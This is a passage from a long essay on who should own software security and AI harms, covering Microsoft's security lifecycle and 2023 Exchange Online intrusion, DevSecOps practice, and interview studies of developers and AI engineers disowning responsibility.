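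Microsoft revised the lifecycle over the next few years. Lipner admitted in 2010 that the first version had been "pretty rough". Microsoft began to require tools that recorded whether teams had complied with each step, in addition to tools that found flaws. It also wrote a version for online services, which have no final release to review. Developers on those services did the most critical security tasks in every short development cycle and the others less often, an approach that other companies later extended under the name DevSecOps. Microsoft later added material on machine learning to the lifecycle, and it uses separate impact assessments to review the wider effects of its AI systems.

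### Fewer security bulletins

Microsoft published the first results in 2004. It counted security bulletins, the notices it issues when it fixes a flaw in software that customers already have. The Windows figures cover only bulletins it rated critical or important.

| Product | Before | After | Fall | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 | 78% | First 320 days after each release |
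| SQL Server 2000 | 13 | 3 | 77% | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 7 | 1 | 86% | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 |

These differences are large, but their size depends on whether one counts bulletins or vulnerabilities. Naraine reported 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61%. Howard said in an interview published by Microsoft that Windows Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year. A bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities, so the two measures may differ.

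Critics also asked whether Microsoft had rated the bulletins for both versions of Windows in the same way. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) explains that the company introduced the "important" rating after Windows 2000 came out, so it re-rated the old bulletins on the new scale. That was the right thing to do, but the raters worked for Microsoft, which would look better if the old bulletins were rated as serious.

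According to Epstein's notes, Lipner used flaws reported from outside because Microsoft could not control those reports, so nobody inside could improve the numbers by looking less hard. However, outsiders report only the flaws they find and choose to disclose, and nobody knows whether they searched Windows Server 2003 as hard as its predecessor. In SQL Server and Exchange, people had already found many of the easier flaws by the time the service packs appeared, so the counts might have fallen somewhat even if developers had not changed how they worked. Microsoft also moved to a monthly schedule for security updates in 2003, which could have affected how many fixes went into each bulletin.

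A count of bulletins can also miss harm to customers. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer shut down many companies' databases. Gordon Mangione, who ran SQL Server at Microsoft, said in CRN's *Microsoft* that his team had delivered the service pack with the fix four days earlier. The worm probably added no bulletins to the "after" column, because Microsoft had already dealt with the flaw.

A later comparison avoids some of these problems because an outsider tested each version in the same way, instead of relying on counts of reported flaws. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky ran fuzzing tests on several versions of Microsoft Office, and Lipner reported that Office 2003 had 126 exploitable flaws while Office 2010 had 7 potential ones. But seven years separate the two versions, and other things besides the lifecycle changed in that time.

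The biggest limitation of this evidence for deciding who should be responsible is that Microsoft changed so much at once. Developers got training, threat models and scanning tools, and their work also went through a Final Security Review. In Microsoft's *Q&A* (2010), Lipner attributed the improvement to more secure code and a smaller attack surface, and the final review had helped to shrink the attack surface of Windows Server 2003. We can't tell from the figures how much of the fall came from developers checking their own work and how much from the people who checked after them.

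Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to make conclusive claims about the lifecycle, but later in the same paper they wrote that experience "demonstrates that the SDL is meeting this test" of whether it removes flaws. Their earlier caution was more justified, because the bulletin counts make it likely that the lifecycle as a whole helped but don't show that moving responsibility to developers was the reason.

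### The 2023 intrusion

In May 2023 a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and outside experts, explains what went wrong.

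When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token that its other services accept as proof of who that person is. The system signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who steals the key can forge tokens. The hackers had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts.

Microsoft had meant to retire this key in March 2021. The company replaced keys for business accounts automatically, but staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021, after a major outage linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. The teams concerned received no alert that an old key was still in use.

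A consumer key also should not have given access to government mailboxes. At customers' request, Microsoft had built a single service that listed the valid keys for both consumer and business accounts. But it did not adequately update the software kits that developers relied on to tell the two kinds of key apart. Exchange Online therefore accepted a token signed with the consumer key as if it came from the business system.

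The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, because the department's staff had written their own alert. The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft then investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had got the key, but still hadn't found the answer by the time the Board finished its review. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation. It realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence for a central part of the explanation, but took six months to publish a correction.

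In April 2024 the Board reported that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. The Board quoted the Gates memo at length, concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos", and recommended that the company consider putting new features aside until its security had improved substantially.

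Stopping key replacement was similar to the recruiters changing the cut-off after the review in the hiring example. It made the system riskier without any change to the code, so a review before release would not have caught it. It was also a harder choice than the one in the memo. Gates had told staff to put security ahead of features, but here security competed with availability, which he had also listed as a goal. Pausing may have looked responsible to people who had just been through an outage. Leaving the pause in place for two years, with no automatic replacement and no alert, is much harder to defend.

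Developers, however, introduced the flaw in checking tokens, and the lifecycle existed to catch such flaws. Either they wrote a threat model for the shared list of keys that missed the danger of a service accepting the wrong kind of key, or they skipped threat modeling, which Microsoft had considered the most important step for almost twenty years. The flaw also lay in how systems worked together, where a developer's sign-off on a single file offers the least protection.

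### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had announced the Secure Future Initiative in response in November 2023, and expanded it after the Board's report. In *Security above all else*, from May 2024, Microsoft put security ahead of all other features and tied part of senior leaders' pay to progress on the company's security plans. It also created deputy chief information security officers, who share responsibility with the engineering teams for managing security risks.

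By September 2024, Microsoft had deputies for every engineering division and had made security part of every employee's performance review, according to its *Securing our future* (2024). Senior leaders reviewed the programme's progress every week, and the board of directors received updates every quarter. The new arrangement partly resembles the three lines of defence. Engineers own the risk, while the deputies support them and form a council under the company's chief information security officer.

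When everyone is responsible for security, there may be no particular person who takes charge of it. Srinivasan and colleagues found this when they told every AI agent in a team that it was responsible for the whole program. Performance reviews are stronger than instructions because an employee who neglects security may lose a promotion. The deputies also give each division a named person to ask about its risks. How well the reviews work will depend on what managers count as a contribution to security, because it is easier to notice that an employee fixed a flaw than that they avoided creating one.

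Microsoft has at least partly repaired both technical failures. According to the September 2024 update, it now stores its signing keys for consumer and business accounts in secure hardware and replaces them automatically. Its standard software kits, which check tokens consistently, covered more than 73% of the tokens that its business identity system issued for Microsoft's own applications.

Progress elsewhere has been uneven. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists 5 of the programme's 28 objectives as nearly complete and 12 as well advanced, which leaves 11 further behind. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), published alongside it, states that 99.6% of employees and devices used phishing-resistant login, and that the company had found and dealt with 99.5% of the live passwords and keys left in its code. It estimates the effort as equivalent to 35,000 engineers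 working full time. In response to an earlier claim that this was the largest such effort in history, the technology writer Paul Thurrott objected in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* that Microsoft had not halted development of its main products the way it had in 2002.

Most of these figures measure work Microsoft has done. They are useful, since Microsoft might have prevented the 2023 intrusion if it had tracked the age of its signing keys. But Lipner had good reason to judge the lifecycle by what outsiders found, and the percentages in the progress reports come from Microsoft's own records. The rule on executive pay has a similar weakness, because it rewards leaders for meeting plans and milestones, which they can do even in a year when hackers breach the company's systems.

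Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes attackers who now use the most capable AI models to find vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks faster than people could by hand. Microsoft has made its own AI system for finding flaws, codenamed MDASH, part of the work of its Windows, Azure and identity teams. Developers may be as tempted to rely on this additional checker as Skitka's students were to rely on their cockpit aid, but it could still be well worth having, as the aid was.

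### Neglect or a fault in the model

The Board treated Microsoft's failure as neglect, and much of the evidence supports this. The company had automated key replacement for business accounts but had not finished doing so for consumer accounts. Its competitors had better controls. None of this suggests that developers are the wrong people to be responsible for security.

A single intrusion by a state's hackers is also poor evidence about the overall quality of Microsoft's code. James Forshaw, an outside researcher, has looked for flaws in Windows since about the time of the memo. He wrote in the 2022 collection that exploitable bugs were definitely harder to find than twenty years earlier, though there were more places to look. Microsoft was celebrating an anniversary and chose the contributors, but Forshaw made a living by finding its mistakes and had little reason to flatter it.

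Still, the lifecycle had a gap, because Microsoft designed it for software that a team finishes and customers then run themselves. Once Microsoft ran the software as a cloud service, somebody also had to replace keys, watch logs and retire old systems, tasks that do not come up for approval before a release. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, wrote in the same collection that the company was now responsible for operating software securely as well as developing it, but by then it had not replaced the consumer keys for months.

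The lifecycle also depended heavily on senior management. Lipner and Howard wrote that the 2002 security pushes would have been much more difficult without top management's active support, and Howard told Naraine in 2005 that the order came from Gates and the chief executive, Steve Ballmer. Developers whose job includes security will still neglect it if managers reward something else. Neglect is therefore a foreseeable way for this model to fail, and a company that adopts it should plan for when its leaders lose interest.

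A separate review team would have the same problem, since the same leaders set its budget and can overrule it. Microsoft already had plenty of specialists. In 2022 it had more than 8,500 security experts, as many people as it had trained in the whole of Windows twenty years before. Many of them were tracking hackers or responding to attacks, so their number alone is not enough to tell whether developers had handed security back to specialists. The Board's findings point to decisions about priorities that more reviewers could have questioned but only senior managers could have reversed.

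## DevSecOps and what developers did when security became their job

Microsoft held its Final Security Review months before it finished a product. A company that updates its website several times a day cannot wait that long, so many companies now practise DevSecOps, short for development, security and operations. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes it as putting security into every phase of development instead of concentrating it in a review at the end. People in the industry call this shifting security "left", because diagrams of software development usually show earlier stages on the left. In practice it mostly means running automated security checks on every code change.

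The usual argument for shifting left is that flaws take less work to fix early. A developer who learns of a mistake the same afternoon still remembers the code. Months later, other people may have written a lot of code that relies on it.

### One change to the code

Suppose the company that ranks job applicants also runs a website where applicants can edit their profiles. A developer writes the editing page, and the code has three flaws. It uses an old version of a library (ready-made code from someone else) with a publicly known vulnerability. It inserts whatever the applicant types directly into a database command, so an attacker could type in a command, a flaw known as SQL injection. It also accepts the account number sent by the applicant's browser without checking that the account is theirs, so anyone who changes the number can edit someone else's profile.

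When the developer submits the change, it enters a pipeline, a series of automatic steps that build, test and release the software. The first tool compares the libraries with a public list of known vulnerabilities, finds the old one and makes the build fail, which blocks the change. The developer switches to a newer version and tries again. A second tool scans the code and flags the database command. The developer has to check whether the warning is real before rewriting the command. The change now passes both tools with the third flaw still in it, because a general-purpose scanner has no information about whose profile an applicant should be able to edit.

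Next, a colleague reads the change. If the colleague is unsure about security, they can ask the team's *security champion*, a developer who is also the team's contact with the security specialists. The champion notices the account number. The developer fixes the problem and adds a test that logs in as one applicant and tries to edit another's profile. The pipeline runs that test on every later change. After release, operations staff watch the site for signs of attack, and the specialists may pay outsiders to try to break in. Any problems they find go back to the developer to fix.

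A failing build blocks a release much as a release gate does, except that nobody has to approve each change. The people who write the rules and grant exceptions decide what can stop a release. If developers can switch off a scan to meet a deadline, the scan is only advisory.

### A few specialists and many developers

The best-known survey of how companies organise this work is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM). Assessors interview staff at each company and record which of about 120 security activities it carries out. Weir, Migues and Williams, in *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, analysed the results for 211 companies up to 2020. The median number of developers was 800 and the median number of central security specialists was 6, so a company at both medians would have had one specialist for every 133 developers.

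Averages look a little better and have hardly changed. Security Boulevard's *[Infographic] BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019) reports one specialist for every 73 developers, compared with one for every 75 the year before. Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) counted about 3,600 specialists and 270,000 developers at 130 firms, again one for every 75. At that ratio, a specialist who spent an entire 40-hour week helping developers could give each one 32 minutes. The same firms had about 7,500 champions, or one for every 36 developers, though 50 of the 130 had none.

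Weir and colleagues found that security activities by developers, and by specialists supporting them, had both increased since about 2017. They had expected specialists to do less for developers as developers did more for themselves. The increase in both suggests that companies gave developers new security work without taking much away from the specialists. However, the survey records only whether a company does an activity, not how much of it. It also covers only companies with a central security team, so it cannot be used to learn what happens when a company abolishes that team.

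Black Duck reports that firms with champions carry out more security activities, but acknowledges that it cannot tell which causes the other. In one passage it reports that more than 80% of the highest-scoring firms and 20% of the lowest-scoring have champions, but in another it gives 88% and 38% for the same groups. Black Duck sells security-testing software, and the survey began with firms that already had a reputation for good security, so I would not put much weight on these correlations even if the numbers agreed.

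More importantly, a firm's score counts its activities. It does not measure how many flaws the firm ships or how long it takes to repair them, so a firm can improve its score without making its software safer. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* cites a review of 51 studies of DevSecOps adoption, whose reviewers found that people often proposed technical solutions to organisational and behavioural problems. They thought this mismatch contributed to the high rate of failed adoption. Microsoft's bulletin counts, despite their problems, are still more useful than these surveys as evidence on flaws.

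### What developers said and what they did

*Security in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Assal and Chiasson, 2018) reports interviews with 13 developers, who described 15 teams at 15 North American companies. Six teams considered security at most stages of development, and nine barely considered it or ignored it. One developer in the second group agreed that security testing was important but did none, because "that's someone else's to do", meaning his company's testers. Another had taken a course on web security but never tried the tools on his own code. He said his managers would hold him responsible for an ordinary bug, but he could "get away with" a security bug.

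The first of these developers disowned the problem, and he had a separate team to hand it to. But the six attentive teams generally had separate reviewers or testers as well, so a second checker did not always make the first one careless. In one of these teams, developers had to justify dismissing a tester's finding. Another team expected the final tests to find no security flaws, and a developer whose code failed them would be "in trouble". Here the second check gave developers a reason to be careful, the opposite of the effect Sagan feared with guards.

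Developers in the attentive teams tried to write secure code, but they still mostly relied on others to check it. Five of them discussed the tests developers ran before handing over their code, and only one of those five consistently tested for security at that stage.

Assal and Chiasson's second paper from the same interviews, *Motivations and Amotivations for Software Security*, distinguishes developers who think security is "not my responsibility" from those who think it is "handled elsewhere". A company can correct the first belief by changing a job description, but the second is harder to correct while the company has a security team, because it is partly true.

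Colleagues mattered too. One developer said seeing other people spend time on security made it seem worthwhile. Another had given up on scanning tools because he did not expect his teammates to use them. People who work together for years can see who is making an effort, which may be why shared responsibility motivated some of these developers but did little for Srinivasan and colleagues' AI agents.

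Attitudes may have changed since then. Developers in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) said that they were responsible for ensuring security when they reviewed code. But front-end and back-end developers each assumed that the other group was dealing with it. Front-end developers write the parts of a program that users see, and back-end developers write the parts that run on a company's servers.

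In *Am I Responsible for End-User's Security?*, Wijayarathna and Arachchilage (2018) had 40 programmers each use a security library for one of four tasks, such as protecting stored passwords or adding a secure login, and then asked them what the security of the result depended on. Six said it depended only on how they had done the task, 24 said both their work and the library, and 10 said only the library.

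Wijayarathna and Arachchilage conclude that most programmers accept responsibility for security, which goes too far because they asked participants what could cause a flaw, not whose job it was to prevent one. A programmer can agree that their code affects security and still think that checking it is a tester's job. The participants said that programmers ought to test for security, but most admitted that they had not, because they lacked the time or the knowledge. Nobody graded their code, so we do not know how much this mattered. The participants were volunteers working for a $15 voucher on programs that nobody would use, and they might have been more careful at work.

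In *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums* (2019), Bai, Akgul and Mazurek searched Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, for answers containing encryption mistakes. A code-matching tool helped them find public projects with the same mistakes. They invited the projects' developers to take a survey, without mentioning security. Of about 2,250 people invited, 133 completed the survey, and 15 of those gave interviews.

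Several of the 15 wanted to leave security to a reviewer, an outside company or a tool. Yet nine of them had written their projects alone, with no review team to rely on. Developers can therefore believe that security is someone else's job even when no one else is there to do it. This weakens the claim that separate review creates the belief but does not refute it, because most of the 15 had also worked as professional developers in the past year and could have picked up the belief in those jobs.

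After the researchers explained the flaws, 11 of the 15 developers could describe how to fix them, but only two fixed them. One deleted his project, one closed his account, and the other 11 changed nothing. Some had a reasonable excuse. Seven thought the flaw didn't matter in their project, in some cases because hardly anyone used it. Bai and colleagues had no comparison group of developers who wrote secure code, who might have said much the same about whose job security was.

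Developers seem to respond more to an explicit request than to a general sense of duty. *Security Responses in Software Development* (Lopez, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which students, freelancers and professionals failed to store passwords securely unless someone told them to. Code reviewers in an experiment by Braz and colleagues also found far more vulnerabilities when the researchers asked them to look. A pipeline prompts developers about security with every change, which may matter more than telling them once a year that security is their job.

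### Alerts without time or authority

Many developers and managers complain that shifting left gave developers extra work without the means to do it. Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025), in *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, interviewed 19 managers, architects and developers at 12 companies in Germany. One manager listed what staff already had to do, from defining requirements to writing three kinds of test, and added, "and then there's security too." Companies that lacked experts gave security tasks to staff who weren't trained for them, and who became overworked and had less time for their original jobs. A manager at one such company wanted a full-time expert embedded in the team.

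Security also tends to get lower priority than new features. Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 15 companies, and 22 of them said that security features mattered but came after functionality. Often this was the customer's choice. Developers can do little about that, and some cannot even persuade their own managers. One of Assal and Chiasson's interviewees asked her managers why nobody worked on security, and they said the company was not focusing on it at the moment.

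Judging security alerts is itself a burden on developers. *Investigating Developer-Reported Software Security Testing Challenges* (2026) analysed 582 Stack Overflow questions about security testing. Questions about what a tool's findings meant and how to act on them had become more prominent over time, and complaints about false alarms often came with complaints that the findings were not explained. If a scanner raises 100 alerts, of which 5 are real, and a developer needs 15 minutes to judge each one, finding the 5 flaws takes 25 hours. A developer whose manager has allowed two hours would sensibly ignore most of the alerts, but the company would still have a record that it warned the developer about all five flaws.

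This is a bad way to assign responsibility, because the developer becomes answerable for the flaws without the time to find them or the power to delay the release. Porter and colleagues give a similar example of an engineer who must both deliver on time and make the product safe.

Some researchers reply that developers should not have to do so much. Wijayarathna and Arachchilage summarise a proposal by Matthew Green and Matthew Smith that security experts should build protection into libraries, so that ordinary programmers never touch the difficult parts. A coding flaw in Bai and colleagues' study shows how much this could help. To protect a password, a program scrambles it many times, which slows down anyone trying to guess it. The researchers recruited 73 of their 133 respondents because those developers' code appeared to scramble passwords fewer than 1,000 times. A library that chose a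 safe number itself and refused a lower one would have prevented the flaw, whatever those developers believed about their responsibilities.

Better tools help in a similar way. One company in Assal and Chiasson's interviews had built a tool that stopped code from compiling if it broke certain rules, and a developer there said that security "sort of comes for free".

But safe defaults can also encourage developers to stop thinking about security. Several of Assal and Chiasson's less attentive teams assumed that their frameworks took care of it, and developers in one team occasionally overlooked or worked around their framework's features. Some flaws also depend on what a program is for. A library can block all edits to a profile by default, but a developer still has to specify who may edit it. I think the reply is right about the many flaws that look the same everywhere, and companies should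 remove those before asking more of their developers. But the reply does not answer the complaint about authority, because no library can make a manager accept a later launch.

### When an AI model writes the code

DevSecOps relies on developers to think about security while they write code, but they increasingly ask an AI model to write it and then read what it produces. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them each do a programming task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks had security problems that the instructions did not mention.

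None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request to the model, by the paper's main count, though one passage says 12 did not. They had been interviewed about security minutes earlier, which should have made them more careful than usual. Only two noticed a security problem that the instructions had left out. One was building a page for updating profiles and saw that the model's code trusted the account number in the request, the same flaw as in the job applicants' website. The other asked the model whether there were any more security concerns, and its answer included a type of attack he had not considered.

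Years of experience did not predict who would catch a flaw, but with only two successes, the study was unlikely to detect a pattern. One participant said he was satisfied with his result for a study but would not have been at work. Gemini 2.5 Pro also dates from 2025, and later models may add such checks without being prompted.

Skitka's results fit developers who use AI better than they fit review teams, because these developers start from a machine's answer, as Skitka's students did in their flight simulations. One of Bappy and colleagues' participants said he had become "lazy" and no longer read code line by line, but still thought the gain in speed was worth it. Skitka's students also did better overall with the aid than without it.

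The gain in speed also makes it harder for the champion to keep up. Another participant said that tasks which used to take a month or more now took a week. If a team submits four times as many changes, the company can run four times as many scans at little cost, but the champion either needs four times as many hours or must spend a quarter of the time on each change. The team depends most on the champion to catch the flaws that scanners miss, such as the account number.

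Companies could use AI for this step too, by having a model check the security of every change in the pipeline, so that the check doesn't depend on a developer thinking of it. But if the same model wrote the code, it may miss the same flaws again, and developers may read the code less carefully if they know a model will check it. Digital IT News' *Black Duck Releases BSIMM16 on AI and Compliance Shifts in AppSec* reports that AI has become the main influence on security priorities at the 111 organisations in the latest survey. This finding reflects the organisations' concerns but doesn't show which arrangement works.

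### Security flaws and ethical harms

Companies were able to give so much security work to developers because tools can find many security flaws, managers can count them and developers can patch them. Almost everyone agrees that SQL injection is a mistake, and it is the same mistake at a bank as at a hospital, so one scanning rule works for both. Outsiders also look for such flaws, some to report them and others to exploit them, so a company that neglects security has a fair chance of finding out. By contrast, a woman whom a hiring model ranks too low will probably never know, so she cannot complain.

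Some ethical harms are similar enough to security flaws that the same pipeline can check for them. The company in the hiring example could make the build fail whenever the share of capable women the model leaves out exceeds the share of capable men it leaves out by more than 5 percentage points. The model would pass at the original cut-off, where the gap was 2 points, but fail at the recruiters' later cut-off, where the gap was 15.

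To run this test, the company needs to know which applicants are capable. It can learn this about the people it hires but not about those it rejects, who are the ones the test is about. Someone also has to decide that 5 points is acceptable and 6 is not, and most developers have no special authority to make that judgement about fairness. The pipeline runs when a developer changes the code, but the recruiters only changed a setting, so the test would not have run unless someone had also scheduled it to check the system in use.

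The table compares several problems that the company might face.

| Problem | Can a tool find it? | Can the company count it? | Who can fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library with a known vulnerability | Yes, from a public list | Yes | The developer, usually by updating it |
| Applicants can edit one another's profiles | Yes, once someone writes a test for it | Yes, once found | The developer |
| Model leaves out more capable women than men | Partly, if the company has data on sex and job performance | Only roughly, because rejected applicants have no performance record | Developers, once someone decides what gap is acceptable |
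| Model writes demeaning feedback to applicants | Partly | Only after people agree on what is demeaning | Developers can make it rarer |
| Employer uses the model to avoid hiring likely union members | No, because the model works as intended | Only if the employer admits it | Whoever can refuse the employer's business |

Not all security problems belong at the top of such a table, and not all ethical harms belong at the bottom. No scan of a code change would have revealed Microsoft's old signing key, for example. A developer can test for unequal error rates about as easily as for many security flaws, once the data exist and someone has set a limit.

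The last row is different because there is nothing to patch. A developer who suspects what the employer is doing can tell a manager, but the remedy is to turn down a paying customer, which developers seldom have the power to do.

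## Interviews with AI engineers and with the staff who review their work

An engineer who builds a model seldom decides which customers get it, and may never learn what they do with it. When researchers ask AI engineers about harm from customers' use of a model, many agree that it could happen but say that dealing with it is someone else's job. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) describes this attitude in detail. It draws on interviews with 27 people who build AI systems at companies, at universities and on open source projects. The companies ranged from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers. All but one of the 27 were men.

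### Passing responsibility along the supply chain

Software engineers split large programs into modules, which other people can use without knowing how they work inside and which a team can repair without touching the rest of the program. The work of building an AI system is similarly divided among many organisations. Widder and Nafus give the example of a camera system that detects people at the edge of a power plant. Academics publish the method, open source developers turn it into a free model, and a contractor trains the model further to work with the plant's equipment. The plant's own staff may then adapt it again.

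Engineers at each stage placed the responsibility elsewhere. A university researcher had developed a general procedure for making models more accurate. He saw no cause for worry in it beyond the ways people can misuse any machine learning. Another engineer far from the final users compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines that a customer uses to make gun barrels.

An engineer in the middle of the chain built machine translation demonstrations from components that others had made. He did not take full responsibility for the components because they came from an open source project. He also did not think it was his job to deal with biased translations, because people looked at his demonstrations for their speed and accuracy scores. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and he thought the final responsibility lay with the client who offered the service to the public.

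Engineers far from the users cannot foresee everything that strangers will do with a general tool, which could excuse some of this. But a technical lead who worked closer to the users talked in a similar way. His company sold virtual reality services to the defence industry, and its staff had met most of its customers. He was still glad that program managers dealt with them, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

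Widder and Nafus took these statements as sincere descriptions of how the work was organised, not as excuses. They argue that engineers learn to see it as good practice not to know what lies outside their own module. This is often right for code, because a programmer who had to understand every component would get very little done. But programmers hide a module's inner workings to spare its users effort, and it does not follow that the maker can ignore what those users do with it.

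Some of the engineers did look beyond their own part. One team supplied tools for detecting whether a picture contains a face, but removed the pieces that would have made it easy to identify the person. Someone could still train the missing part, but it would take more work. The engineers who said they had no control over later uses had overlooked this kind of partial control.

### Ethics forms and who fills them in

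Several interviewees worked at companies that required an ethics or privacy assessment. These assessments make thinking about harm part of someone's job, if only briefly, but many of the questions were about things the engineers did not know. One engineer filling in a privacy questionnaire needed help from IT staff to explain how the company secured its storage. Another, who worked on a product that scans people's bodies, thought he would overstep his authority by answering questions about the wider business. A researcher who talked to customers might have answered such questions better, but said that filling in the form "was not my role".

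Some teams passed the paperwork to people with less status. One had a contractor write its first *model card*, a short document that states what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. A contractor on another team was frustrated that he had to do ethics tasks the team had left undone. A woman felt that colleagues had pigeonholed her into "release steps", administrative work that nobody else wanted. Engineers often justified their lack of interest by saying they preferred to work on features customers would see.

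A junior contractor can write a good model card but has usually not made the choices it describes. Suppose the developers of a hiring model noticed during training that it ranks people with career breaks too low. The contractor will learn this only by asking the right question or repeating the developers' test. Delegating the card this way satisfies the requirement and lets the developers tell a reviewer that the card is finished, but it loses much of the information the requirement was meant to collect.

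Bias and privacy got more attention than other harms. Nearly half of the interviewees brought up privacy laws or similar rules, and engineers had learned from well-known scandals that a model can work worse for some groups than others. Widder and Nafus add that engineers could turn narrow versions of both problems into a defined task, such as comparing error rates, which did not slow development much. They could still miss a broader version of the same problem. One man who did AI research for the military worried about measurable bias in weapons, but less about bias in his customers' choice of whom to target.

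### Three remedies

Widder and Nafus propose three ways forward, each of which departs from modular working to a different degree. To compare them, suppose one company trains a general language model, a second turns it into a tool for ranking job applicants, and an employer buys the tool.

| Remedy | What the companies would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Work within the modules | Each company adds what it knows to a model card that travels with the system, and managers decide who writes each part | A harm that belongs to nobody's part stays off the card |
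| Strengthen the connections between modules | The employer asks its supplier for the card and for evidence about the training data, and the contract obliges the supplier to answer | Applicants still have no assured say, and harmful uses become harder but not impossible |
| Reject modular working | Developers, recruiters and applicants design a tool for this one employer, and may decide not to build it | The work is slow and expensive, and the developers may still need general-purpose tools from elsewhere |

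The first remedy is the easiest to adopt because engineers have to do only what they are assigned. It depends on a manager who can see all the modules and notice what is missing. In the hiring example, the first company might list the languages it tested, the second might report error rates for men and women, and the employer might add its cut-off. The card will not help if nobody is assigned to check whether the cut-off has changed.

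The second remedy uses motives the interviewees already had. Several said that a reputation for responsible AI could win customers, and worried about scandals that might follow them personally. A customer who asks awkward questions gives an engineer a commercial reason to find the answers. But startups may have reasons to hide what they know. Widder and Nafus cite research in which AI entrepreneurs hid their ethics work from investors who didn't want them to admit limitations.

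An example of the third remedy is a software form for new patients that the researcher Mary Gray's team made with community health workers in North Carolina. The work took 19 months of weekly meetings and six months of biweekly ones. A hospital could reasonably decide this was worthwhile. A company whose general-purpose model has millions of users could not work this way with all of them, but it could for a few of the riskiest uses.

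Nobody in the study had tried all three proposals and compared the results. The second seems the most promising for the problem interviewees described, because it gives an engineer at one company a reason to find out what is happening at the next.

### Disowning without a reviewer

The interviews are good evidence that some AI engineers disown responsibility for harm, but much weaker evidence that separate reviewers are the cause. One engineer said that he had no time in his normal week to think about responsible AI and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it. He was not counting on a review team to do the work. The translation engineer was counting on another engineer and then a client. These engineers mostly passed responsibility to developers, customers or managers.

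This suggests that any division of labour can lead people to disown responsibility. A review team divides the labour further, so it could make the problem worse, but Widder and Nafus had no comparison group to test this. Bai and colleagues had a similar difficulty with programmers who worked alone but left security to others.

Comparing companies that have reviewers with companies that don't would not settle the question either. A company may hire reviewers because its engineers were already neglecting harm, which would make it look as if the reviewers caused the neglect. Or its leaders may care about preventing harm, which may lead them to hire reviewers and also make its engineers unusually careful. Researchers would learn more by following the same engineers from before a review team arrives until some time after, and by recording which tests they run as well as what they say.

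### Engineers who object and lose

Engineers might also fail to address harm because they lack the power to do so. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had had ethical concerns about a system and what happened next. They received 115 responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Respondents had been programming for an average of 17 years, so inexperience does not explain their difficulty in acting on their concerns.

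One engineer had to write software that decided whether a property qualified for insurance. His instructions were to round the property's coordinates, which could put a house on the wrong side of a boundary and deny its owner cover. He suggested that the software answer "maybe" near the boundary so that someone would check. The client said she didn't care. His manager later threatened to fire him if he did not do the work, and he resigned.

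The same man had once reported an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes. After several serious accidents, everyone was anxious to get the simulations right, and his employer investigated at once. His character and willingness to speak up were presumably much the same in both cases, but the people in charge wanted the problem solved only in the crane case.

Widder and colleagues sort concerns by how much of the business they involve, from a bug, to a feature, to a whole product, to the company's reason for existing. The broader the concern, the harder it is to resolve. An engineer who worked on fraud prevention for a payday lender said that he objected to payday lending itself. He thought there was no point in raising this, because he would be asking the founders to close their company.

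Finances and immigration status also affected what engineers felt able to do. Some had savings or relatives who could support them if they resigned. Others had families to feed, or held work visas that would give them very little time to find another job before they had to leave the country. A few engineers successfully objected to work they were asked to do. One thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients, so he refused to do it and told his manager to discipline or fire him. The managers then reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

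People with a grievance were more likely to answer this survey, and Widder and colleagues make no claim about how common such concerns are. A more recent survey suggests they are common. According to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo analysed 421 developers' answers from 2024. More than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. Regret can come afterwards, though, so the figure does not show how many saw the harm in time or tried to prevent it.

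The supply chain interviews also show signs of powerlessness. Executives at one company cancelled two of a team's large contracts over ethical concerns. An engineer on the team agreed with the decision, but learned of it from an announcement and wished that staff could have taken part. Another team disliked a project to track the movements of garment workers. One of its engineers had seen on video that the workers worked from six in the morning until nine at night. The engineers cared about the harm but did not object openly. Instead, they gave the project low priority until the client lost interest.

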